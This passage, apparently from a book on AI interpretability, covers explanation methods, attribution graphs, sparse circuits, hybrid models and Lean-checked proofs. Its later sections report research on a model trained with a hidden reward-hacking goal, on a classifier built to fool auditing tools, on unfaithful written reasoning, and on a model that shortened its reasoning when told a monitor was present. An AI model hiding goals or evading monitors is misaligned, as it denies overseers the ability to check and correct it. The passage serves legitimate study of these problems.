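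The solution from Rudin's group is a neural network with a prototype layer. During training, the network selects small parts of the training pictures as prototypes of each species, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. Given a new picture, it measures how closely parts of it resemble each prototype, multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results. The prediction depends on those similarities, so a user who looks at them sees part of the actual calculation rather than an explanation made up afterwards. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on.

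But similarity is still computed by an opaque network. In her caption for the sparrow, Rudin writes that one prototype "seems to be comparing" the bird's head, so even the designers have to guess. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), Hoffmann and colleagues showed that image compression, or changes too small to notice, could make such a network score images as similar when people see no resemblance.

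Language is difficult in a similar way, because the effect of a word depends on the words around it. A scoring system that gives a film review a point for "good" will also give a point for "not good" and "could have been good". Scoring pairs of words helps a little, but 50,000 words make over a billion pairs, and the meaning of many sentences depends on more than two words or on word order.

### Which questions a computer can answer quickly

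Models can also be compared mathematically, by how much computation it takes to explain their predictions. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) did this in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* for models that turn yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output.

For example, suppose a linear model gives a field 4 points for wet soil, 3 for no grazing, 2 for sun and 1 for a nearby path, and predicts that the plant will spread if the total is at least 6. A field with all four scores 10. The ecologist might ask:

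- **What is the fewest number of changes that would reverse the prediction?** Remove the largest points first. Without wet soil the total is 6, which is still enough. With grazing as well it is 3, so the answer is two.
- **What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the prediction?** Wet soil and no grazing give 7 points whatever else is true, and no single fact is enough, so the answer is again two.
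- **How many possible fields get a yes?** Of the 16 combinations, 7 reach 6 points.

We can answer the first two questions by sorting the points, even with thousands of features. Answering the third requires counting combinations of features, and 100 features have about 10³⁰ combinations. A fourth question is whether a given set of facts, such as sun and wet soil, guarantees the prediction.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
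|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that reverse the prediction | quick | quick | hard |
| Whether given facts guarantee the prediction | quick | quick | hard |
| Smallest set of facts that guarantees it | hard | quick | harder still |
| How many possible inputs get a yes | quick | hard | hard |

"Quick" means the work grows at a manageable rate as the model gets bigger. "Hard" means no known method is quick in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists, though nobody has proved it. Finding the smallest guarantee for a neural network would probably stay hard even for a computer that could instantly solve the problems in the first row.

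The path to a prediction in a decision tree always guarantees that prediction, but it may include facts that don't matter. Suppose a tree tests whether the soil is wet, then tests for grazing on both branches, and predicts that the plant spreads in every ungrazed field. The path for a wet, ungrazed field includes both facts, though the lack of grazing alone is enough. In a large tree, finding the smallest set of facts that guarantees a prediction can be very hard, even though the path to each prediction seems to explain it.

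The last question is easier to answer for linear models than it appears from the table. Barceló and colleagues show that counting is quick if the weights are small whole numbers, because a program can keep track of how many combinations reach each total. Scoring systems like RiskSLIM's have such weights. For other linear models, a program can approximate the count quickly, which isn't possible for neural networks under the usual assumptions.

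Barceló and colleagues also found that, for a restricted kind of neural network, the first question is harder with 36 layers than with 6, if another unproved assumption holds.

These results support the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks, but they don't rank trees against linear models. They also concern how much work a computer must do in the worst case. A computer can answer the first question about a linear model with 4,000 weights almost instantly, but no person could read that model. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability.

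*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) compares explaining one prediction with explaining a whole model. For linear models, it is harder to find features that settle every prediction than features that settle a single one, while for trees and neural networks it is easier. According to *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025), a small number of decision trees voting together can be explained efficiently, but linear models voting together can't, even when their number is fixed. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) finds that additive models can be hard to explain, depending on the type of input and the kind of explanation. Building a neural network as a sum of one-feature networks can make it easier to explain, but only in some of these cases.

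## Neural networks, in which every number is visible and few reasons are

Suppose again that a plant spreads only on wet sand and dry clay. A very small neural network can represent this pattern exactly. Let x₁ be 1 for wet soil and 0 for dry, and let x₂ be 1 for clay and 0 for sand. The plant spreads when exactly one input is 1, a function called exclusive-or.

The network has two hidden units, which sit between the inputs and the output. Each adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero:

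h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

| Field | x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry sand | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wet sand | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dry clay | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wet clay | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first unit counts how many of the two conditions hold. The second comes on only when both hold, and its weight of −2 then cancels the count. Nothing else happens in this network, so the explanation is complete.

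Another network gives the same four answers without counting. Its unit max(0, x₁ − x₂) detects wet sand, its unit max(0, x₂ − x₁) detects dry clay, and its output is their sum. For a damp field of mixed soil, with both inputs at 0.5, the counting network gives 1 and the detecting network gives 0. The ecologist can tell which network she has by reading the weights, but not by testing only the four original kinds of field.

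### Why this reading fails in a large network

Qwen3-235B, a language model that anyone can download, has 235 billion weights. Reading them at one per second would take more than 7,400 years. Length is only part of what makes the model hard to understand, since a phone book is also long but easy to understand.

The ecologist could read the small network because its inputs had names and each unit did one job. Training changes the weights to improve the output, and doesn't require each unit to do one job or match a human concept. So a person can look up any weight in a large network and find no idea that it corresponds to. Vafa and colleagues had all 109 million weights of their orbit network and still had to work out its rule from its predictions.

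A network can also store more concepts than it has units. Suppose two units have to carry three facts about a field, and each fact adds its own pair of numbers to them:

| Fact | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Wet | 1 | 0 |
| Clay | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Grazed | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later unit detects a fact by multiplying the two values by that fact's pair, adding the results and replacing a negative total with zero. If the field is only wet, the values are 1 and 0, so "wet" scores 1 and the other two facts score 0. If the field is wet clay, the values are 0.5 and 0.87, and "wet" and "clay" each score about 0.5. If all three facts hold, the values cancel out and every score is zero.

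This scheme works well if the facts seldom occur together. Most concepts are absent from most sentences, so a language model could represent a great many concepts this way. But the first unit now responds to all three facts, and two of the facts are spread over both units, so the first unit has no single meaning.

Researchers call this superposition. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives it as one likely reason why the neurons, or hidden units, of language models usually do several unrelated jobs. A single weight can also take part in many computations and do something different in each. The complexity results for neural networks show that even a computer may take impractically long to find which facts settled an output.

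### One question, eighty answers

Once training stops, a neural network is a fixed function, as deterministic as the logistic equation. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

Randomness enters when the software picks a token, and developers choose how much. They usually make each token's probability proportional to e^(score/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. If three tokens score 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 1, and about 87%, 12% and 2% at 0.5. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the highest-scoring token. A developer who saves the seed can repeat the random draws, as in the birth–death simulation.

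A language model can answer the same request differently even at a temperature of 0, which should make its answers identical. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at Thinking Machines, an American AI developer, gave Qwen3-235B the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The most common answer appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

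The differences begin with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. But if you add the fours first, you get 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

A language model can respond differently to the same prompt mainly because a server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the software adds up long sums. The resulting tiny rounding difference can reverse the ranking of two nearly equal scores, and the model then generates all the later tokens from the changed text. Many engineers had blamed graphics chips, whose processors finish their work in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines showed that this wasn't the main cause. When its researchers multiplied the same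 two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on one chip, they got identical results.

The researchers rewrote the routines so that they always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers then matched. In a speed test on a smaller model, the best version of their fix took 42 seconds to handle 1,000 requests, compared with 26 seconds for the ordinary software.

The original server was already deterministic if we count everyone's requests as its input. An individual user can't see the other requests, so she is in the same position as Ashby's chemist before he allowed for the chloride.

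Repeatable answers let an investigator rerun a bad one and study it, but they don't show why the network produced it. After the fix, the network produced the same biography 1,000 times with the same 235 billion weights, and the researchers knew no more than before about why it wrote "Queens".

### Explaining a network from outside

Some methods leave the network closed and build an account of its output from further queries. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced one of the best known, LIME, in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). It works roughly like this:

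1. Take the case to explain, such as a field of wet sand.
2. Make up many variations of it and get the network's output for each.
3. Give more weight to the variations that are most like the original.
4. Fit a small linear model to the weighted results and show the user its coefficients.

LIME's explanation of the exclusive-or network depends on how step 3 weights the fields, even though the network stays the same. If all four kinds of field count equally, the best linear model has coefficients of zero for wetness and sand, as though neither mattered. If each changed fact halves a field's weight, both coefficients are one third.

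Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee proposed SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It starts from the model's average output, reveals the facts about a case one at a time, and credits each fact with the resulting change in the output. It then averages each fact's credit over every order in which the facts could be revealed.

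If the four kinds of field are equally common, the average output is 0.5. Revealing that the soil is wet changes nothing, since the plant spreads in half of the wet fields too. Revealing next that the soil is sand raises the output to 1, so sand gets a credit of 0.5. In the opposite order, wetness gets the 0.5. Averaged over the two orders, each fact gets 0.25, and together these credits add up to the rise from 0.5 to 1.

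For a field of wet clay, SHAP gives wetness −0.25. The network responds to the combination of wetness and soil, but the ecologist might conclude that it is inconsistent about whether water is good for the plant. SHAP also gives the same numbers for the counting network and the detecting network, because it uses only their outputs for the four kinds of field.

Such explanations can still be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed its predictions to 27 students who knew some machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

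LIME and SHAP are less reliable if the model's owner has something to hide. Both methods test a model on made-up cases, which often don't look like real people. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built a classifier that detected these cases and judged them by an irrelevant feature, while judging real defendants by race. In the resulting explanations, the decisions tended to be attributed to the irrelevant feature. SHAP was harder to fool than LIME, but an auditor couldn't rely on either to reveal the use of race.

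Access to a neural network's weights doesn't automatically reveal the reasons for its outputs. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, tested methods that highlight the important parts of a picture. Some of these methods use the network's weights. Replacing the trained weights with random ones left the highlights from several methods much the same, so those highlights can't have shown much about what the network had learned.

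Rudin objects more generally that if an explanation matched a network on every input, people could use the explanation instead of the network. An explanation simpler than the network must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the user usually doesn't know where. This is a good argument against treating LIME or SHAP as a record of the network's reasons, as MYCIN's trace was of its own. They are still worth running because they can find a clue like the snow with little effort, and someone can then test the clue by removing the snow from the pictures.

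### Tracing a single answer

Attribution graphs are an attempt to follow the steps inside the network. Lindsey and colleagues used them on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer, the AI company Anthropic. The model's neurons are hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate the neurons' activity with 30 million artificial units called features, only a few of which are active at once. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activated them.

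For a given prompt, a program calculates how strongly each active feature affects the others and the output, then discards the weaker connections to leave a graph. The researchers then group related features by hand. The features imitate the network imperfectly, so the graph also includes "error" terms, which nobody can interpret, for whatever the features missed.

In one example, when prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model output "Austin". The graph had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin". It also had a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

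The graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers intervened in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with the California ones, it answered "Sacramento". A LIME explanation could have shown that the word "Dallas" mattered, but not that the network used Texas as an intermediate step.

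In a medical example, the prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and pain under her ribs, and asked which other symptom to check. The model suggested visual disturbances. Its features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never named the condition. With these features suppressed, the model suggested asking about poor appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem. In another example, about a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, the graph didn't show whether the model had weighed heart failure against other diagnoses.

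The researchers got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, a figure they say is hard to measure precisely. All their published case studies come from these successes, and even there the graphs capture only a small part of what the network does. The method also takes the network's attention patterns as given. Attention is how a transformer moves information from one part of a text to another, so a graph can include information carried forward from "Dallas" without explaining why the network attended to that word.

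### Training a network to be easier to read

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to keep the network from becoming tangled in the first place. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one in a thousand remained in their sparsest models. A neuron with few connections can't easily share a computation with hundreds of others.

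They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could do it with everything else frozen at its average value. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well. Performance fell badly when they removed only the circuit and left the rest of the network running, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

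One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the right mark, single or double. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first layer, one neuron comes on for any opening quotation mark.
2. Another neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second signal to the end of the text.
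4. The copied signal determines which mark the model writes.

This is almost as readable as the exclusive-or network. Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average is high enough to suggest a list inside a list.

Anyone who understands this circuit can predict how it will fail. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but the same two among 40 tokens average 0.05, less than the 0.1 for a single bracket among 10. Long lists should therefore confuse the model, and they did. They also confused dense models of similar ability. The researchers also made the model write an extra closing bracket by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. These correct predictions of errors are better evidence of understanding than a plausible diagram, because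 the researchers hadn't used those inputs to find the circuit.

Gao and colleagues explained only three circuits in detail. They chose circuits that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. They were less sure about the third, which keeps track of whether a variable holds text or a set. The readable networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of the same ability, and the researchers don't expect such networks ever to match the best models.

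Researchers have tried linking a sparse network to an existing dense one, with trained "bridges" that translate the activity of each into the other. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse network and carried the change across, the dense network became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second test, on when to write a colon, had a weaker effect. These are early results on small models, and it isn't clear that the bridges would work for more complicated behaviour.

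A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights instead of circuits and reports that a substantial share of the surviving weights in sparse transformers can be explained individually, which isn't true of dense models. Sparse networks are therefore useful for practising how to interpret weights, but the networks people actually use are still dense.

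### Reading words that the model doesn't write

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic developed the Jacobian lens, a way to read a large commercial model using fewer resources. It translates the activity at one layer into a ranked list of words (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026).

Let h be the list of numbers at that layer. If someone changes h slightly, the numbers at the final layer change too, both at that token and at later ones. The researchers measured these effects over 1,000 texts and averaged them into a table, J. The model already has a table, W, that turns the final layer's numbers into scores for tokens. Apart from a rescaling step, the lens calculates:

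word scores = W·J·h

The averaging shows what a pattern of activity generally makes the model more likely to write, not just its effect in one sentence.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens showed it in the model's middle layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, the answer changed to 6.

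They repeated this kind of swap on 50 two-step questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the answer that fitted the new word in 54% of cases, and both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5 did so in 70%. In a broader test, they swapped countries, months, animals and numbers in 16 kinds of question. The swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for numbers, perhaps because the model doesn't represent small numbers in the form the lens detects.

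When a swap works, it shows that the network uses the pattern. Nobody had shown this for the force signal in the orbit network. Without such a test, the lens can mislead. While the model processed a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" whether the task was to name the language or to continue the text. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" made the model name the wrong language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

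The patterns the lens can express never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activity at any layer. They seem to matter more than that share suggests, since they produced most of the effect when the researchers swapped the unspoken step in two-step questions. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, Claude could still speak fluently and recall simple facts when researchers blocked these patterns, but lost more complex abilities.

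The lens can also only show concepts that have a single token as a name, so it splits "prompt injection" into two words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model connects them. The lens's output for roughly the first third of the network is mostly unreadable, and the researchers don't know whether the lens or the network is the cause. Most of the published tests are on Anthropic's own models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* repeats a small example on an open model.

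### What an auditor gains from looking inside

In the Dallas and spider examples, the researchers already knew what a sensible intermediate step would be. An auditor looking for a hidden fault doesn't have that knowledge. Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this harder case in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

Developers often use a program called a reward model to score a language model's answers during training, and these programs have flaws that a language model can exploit. Researchers trained a language model to have the secret goal of getting high scores from reward models wherever it could, including by exploiting flaws it had learned about only from invented documents. One supposed flaw was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where it didn't belong.

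Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the goal. The fourth, which could only send the model queries, did not.

This supports giving auditors more than the ability to query a model. But it doesn't show how much the weights contributed, because the fourth team also lacked the training data, which can be searched for suspicious claims without understanding the network. Only one team was limited to queries, so its failure could also be partly due to bad luck or to who was on the team. A cleaner test would give some teams the weights without the data and others the data without the weights.

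Later work found traces of the same kind of goal inside a network. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model trained in this way that recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. Features for the flaws of reward models were active in every conversation, whatever the topic. Suppressing these features changed the answer to "vegetables". But most of the push towards chocolate came from other features that respond to recipes in general, as if training had made recommending it a habit. The Jacobian lens also showed the words "reward" and "bias" in a model of this type.

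The researchers in these later studies knew about the goal, so their results don't show that an auditor would have noticed it. Lindsey and colleagues think their method could easily miss an important problem, and that finding nothing would be only modest evidence that a model was safe.

### What a model's written reasoning reveals

Asking a language model for its reasons is much easier than tracing its features, but the explanation it gives may be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly gave 95 as the sum of 36 and 59. When asked how, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

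The attribution graph showed a different method. One group of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ended in 5. Together they gave 95. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations but learned to add separately, so its explanation need not match its method.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer, known as a chain of thought, can be better evidence. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out before it produces a token. When a problem needs more steps, the model can write down an intermediate result and read it back. If it needs that text to reach the answer, the text is part of the computation.

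Even then, the text may misrepresent the rest. In one of the attribution studies, the model started from the answer it was supposed to reach and worked backwards to invent a step that would lead there. Gurnee and colleagues found a different mismatch when they made Sonnet 4.5 begin a reply by choosing an option it had earlier rejected. The lens showed "BUT" right after the choice. In 88% of cases the model still argued for the option, and its text gave no sign of the conflict.

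Developers nevertheless use written reasoning to watch for bad behaviour, often with a second AI system as the reader. They call the reasoning "monitorable" to the extent that the reader can tell from it what the model is doing. In September 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the document that describes the model's safety tests, reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, as Gizmodo noted. In one test, telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

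OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. Astra is also OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI gives several reasons not to overinterpret the decline. Its evidence that Astra could evade monitors came largely from tests in which it was instructed to do so. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding coded messages in innocent-looking text, and it thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That seems plausible, since a model can do a short task without writing anything down. Overall, Astra was also less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions.

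But a model that behaves better in tests and reveals less in its reasoning is harder to check when the tests miss something. The Stack quotes Tomek Korbak of OpenAI as saying he is "deeply worried by the trend" and that this kind of monitoring has "no good substitute now". The Jacobian lens can't yet replace this monitoring. Gurnee and colleagues say that checking the lens is not enough to catch every dangerous plan, partly because a bad habit that training has reinforced often enough might run without any of its words appearing there.

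## Combining opaque models with transparent ones

Since nobody can yet interpret a large network reliably, many engineers give it only part of a job and leave the rest to equations, rules or a checker that people can follow. How much this helps depends on what passes between the parts. The network can supply a number for an equation, a symbol for a logical argument, or a finished answer for another program to test.

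### A network inside an equation

Suppose a biologist grows yeast in a flask of sugar solution. Let X be the grams of living yeast per litre and S the grams of sugar. She knows from earlier measurements that each gram of sugar makes about half a gram of yeast, but she doesn't know how fast the yeast grows at each level of sugar. She can write

dX/dt = μ(S)·X

dS/dt = −μ(S)·X/Y, with Y = 0.5

and let a small neural network supply the growth rate μ. Rebner and colleagues call this a hybrid model, a kind of grey-box model in which mechanistic equations form the backbone and the learned part fills a well-defined slot, such as a rate.

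Nobody measures μ directly, so the training program infers it from the measured yeast and sugar. The program starts with random weights, solves the equations from the known starting amounts, compares the resulting curves with the measurements, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. The biologist should also multiply the network's output by S, so that growth stops when the sugar runs out. Otherwise the model could predict continued yeast growth with a negative amount of sugar.

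Some conclusions don't depend on the network. If you multiply the second equation by Y and add it to the first, the right-hand sides cancel, so X + 0.5S never changes. In a flask that starts with 0.2 grams of yeast and 10 grams of sugar per litre, X + 0.5S stays at 5.2.

| Conclusion | What it depends on | Does it survive a badly fitted network? |
|---|---|---|
| The yeast never exceeds 5.2 grams per litre | the sugar balance | yes |
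| Half the sugar is gone when the yeast reaches 2.7 grams | the sugar balance | yes |
| The yeast reaches 2.7 grams after seven hours | the balance and the network | no |
| Growth slows below a certain level of sugar | the network | no |

If μ is proportional to S, the two equations reduce to the logistic equation with K = 5.2. Unlike Verhulst's equation, this model explains the value of K, because the amount of sugar determines it.

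The biologist can also plot μ against S and read the curve, although it doesn't explain why yeast grows at those rates. If μ also depended on temperature, acidity and oxygen, she could no longer show the whole relationship on one graph. Rabiei and colleagues describe work that uses symbolic regression in such cases to look for a readable formula.

They also list non-identifiability and poor extrapolation among the main risks of hybrid models. Suppose the yeast divides at a rate of 0.5 per hour and dies at 0.1, so the living yeast grows at 0.4 per hour, and each gram of it uses a gram of sugar per hour. If the biologist has to fit Y as well, a model with no deaths, a growth rate of 0.4 and a Y of 0.4 will match both measurements while sugar is plentiful. The equations look mechanistic, but they leave out death, and the network has compensated for the omission. When the sugar runs out, the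 real culture starts to shrink, but the model's doesn't.

The failure is more obvious when the model extrapolates. If the training flasks had at most 10 grams of sugar per litre, the network's predicted rate at 200 grams per litre is a guess. The mass balance still sets a limit on the amount of yeast, but that limit is correct only if each gram of sugar still makes half a gram of yeast.

Physics-informed neural networks enforce the equations less strictly than the flask model, which can't violate its sugar balance whatever its weights are. A physics-informed network produces the whole growth curve, and training penalises departures from the equations, so small violations can remain.

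### A network that supplies symbols

The farmer told his five-rule program whether water was standing on the soil. In a neuro-symbolic system, a network could determine this from a photograph and pass the result to the rules. If the soil is dry but sunlight is glaring off a plastic sheet, the network could mistake the glare for water.

| Step | Source | Statement | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
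| 1 | network | Water stands on the soil after rain | no |
| 2 | network | The lower leaves are yellow | yes |
| 3 | rule 1 | The drainage is poor | no |
| 4 | rule 2 | The roots are short of air | no |
| 5 | rule 3 | The farmer should dig a drain | no |

The program applied every rule correctly, so the proof is valid, but its conclusion is false because the symbol in step 1 was wrong. A valid proof guarantees a true conclusion only if its premises are true. With the right symbol, the program would have used the same rules to recommend fertiliser.

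The trace is still useful, because the farmer can see that the advice depends on standing water, which he can check himself. But it doesn't explain why the network reported water, and a longer argument would give him more to check. If a proof uses ten symbols and the network gets each one right 95% of the time, with independent errors, all ten are right only about 60% of the time.

Bennetot and colleagues built a similar system for classifying pictures, with a logistic regression in place of the rules. A network marks the parts of an object in the picture, and the regression identifies the object from those parts. They train the two separately, so the network learns to find parts by training on pictures whose parts are already labelled. They report accuracy close to that of existing models.

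Training the network on its symbols matters, because a system that learns only from final answers can get them right with the wrong symbols. For the plant that spreads only on wet sand and dry clay, a network might label each photograph "wet" or "dry" and "clay" or "sand", and the rule would predict that the plant spreads if exactly one of "wet" and "clay" applies. A network that gets both labels backwards every time will still predict correctly, since swapping both leaves the rule's answer unchanged. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato et al., 2023) calls this a reasoning shortcut. The proofs would look correct, and the error would show only when someone used the "wet" label for another purpose, such as deciding when to water.

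It isn't clear how much people gain from these explanations in practice. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviews 273 studies that combine deep learning with symbols, about 45% of them hybrids. Few of the studies had tested their explanations on people, and their evaluation methods varied too much for easy comparison.

### Letting a small program check the answer

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some effort. Once someone suggests 83 and 97, anybody can check them by multiplying, whether they came from a mathematician, a neural network or a lucky guess.

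Proof checkers do the same for mathematics. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one can write them as 2m and 2n. Their sum is 2m + 2n, which equals 2(m + n), an even number. In a language such as Lean, the author has to justify each step by a definition, an axiom or a theorem that the checker has already accepted. If the author writes 2(m − n) by mistake, the checker rejects the proof.

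Lean includes a lot of software to help people write proofs, but only a small part of it, the kernel, decides whether a proof is correct. The kernel checks everything that the other software or an AI system produces, so the check doesn't depend on either being free of mistakes. People can inspect the kernel's code, and some have written independent kernels to check the same proofs. A reader who trusts the kernel can rely on a proof without trusting the author or understanding how the author found it. She still needs to read the theorem's statement and check which axioms the proof uses, because an author could assume the very thing he had to prove.

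A machine-checked proof can save a lot of reading. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, OpenAI published ten results in August 2026, each with a Lean proof, and they took up 249 pages. Someone who only wants to know whether the results are true can concentrate on the formal statements and the definitions behind them.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

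Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts. A referee can miss a sign error, but a proof checker will reject a formal proof that depends on one.

About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the rest to be right or repairable, but some to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. Specialists can't read them all quickly. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and thought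 seven were relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof.

### Proving the wrong thing

A checker can't tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended. The twin prime conjecture, for example, holds that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. One way to write this formally is:

- For every number n, there is a larger number p such that p is prime **and** p + 2 is prime.

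Suppose the author slips and writes:

- For every number n, there is a larger number p such that **if** p is prime, **then** p + 2 is prime.

The second statement is trivial because any even number above both n and 2 satisfies it. Such a number isn't prime, so the "if" never applies. The checker will correctly accept this proof, which proves nothing about twin primes. In a real research problem, the mistake could be in one of dozens of definitions that the statement uses.

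A related mismatch affects OpenAI's best-known result, its September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, which found that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the proof in the paper. Hansen thinks the code reflects a correct solution, so the mistake probably isn't fatal. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But a mathematician who studies the paper to learn why the result holds is studying a different argument from the one the computer checked.

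To check a proof, people also need access to it. In October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a strict mathematical sense. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Until OpenAI releases the proof, other people have to rely on what the committee or OpenAI says about it.

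### Cellular automata as supervisors

Kalmykov and Kalmykov want transparent programs to supervise neural networks much more broadly. Their proposal, explicitly explainable AI (XXAI), would use deterministic cellular automata to check that a network's decisions are reliable, safe and ethical, during and after training. They argue that human supervision is too slow and expensive, and note that the existing automated alternative relies on another neural network.

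The Kalmykovs' evidence consists entirely of their ecological models of population growth, population collapse and competing species. None of these models involves a neural network or a decision that anyone needed to check for safety. The Kalmykovs nevertheless write that their analysis "fully confirmed" the proposal.

Before the automaton could check a network's advice about a drug dose, someone would have to decide what the automaton's cells, states and neighbours represent, and derive its rules from a general theory of medicine. The Kalmykovs accept that this groundwork is missing. They call for a universal set of explicit concepts and an ethical goal common to humans and AI, and suggest basing both on V. L. Kalmykov's theory of living systems. Something would also have to translate the network's advice into cell states. If another network did that, it could supply a wrong symbol, and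 the automaton would then apply its rules correctly to the wrong input.

They also claim that automata avoid the combinatorial explosion, in which a program has too many possibilities to search, because the running time grows only in proportion to the size of the system and the length of its rules. That is true of one run from one starting point, but a safety check usually has to establish that none of an enormous number of situations leads to harm, and one run provides little evidence about the others.

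A deterministic program can supervise an opaque one, as Lean does in mathematics. This works there because mathematicians have already given their subject exact definitions. The supervising program doesn't need to be a cellular automaton.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proof checking to the effects of AI systems on the world. In its framework, a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

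For example, suppose a neural network works the gates of a farm reservoir with banks 3 metres high. The specification is that the water never reaches the top. The world model has three assumptions:

- With the gates shut, the water rises by at most 0.2 metres an hour.
- The gates take up to an hour to open.
- Once they are open, the water falls.

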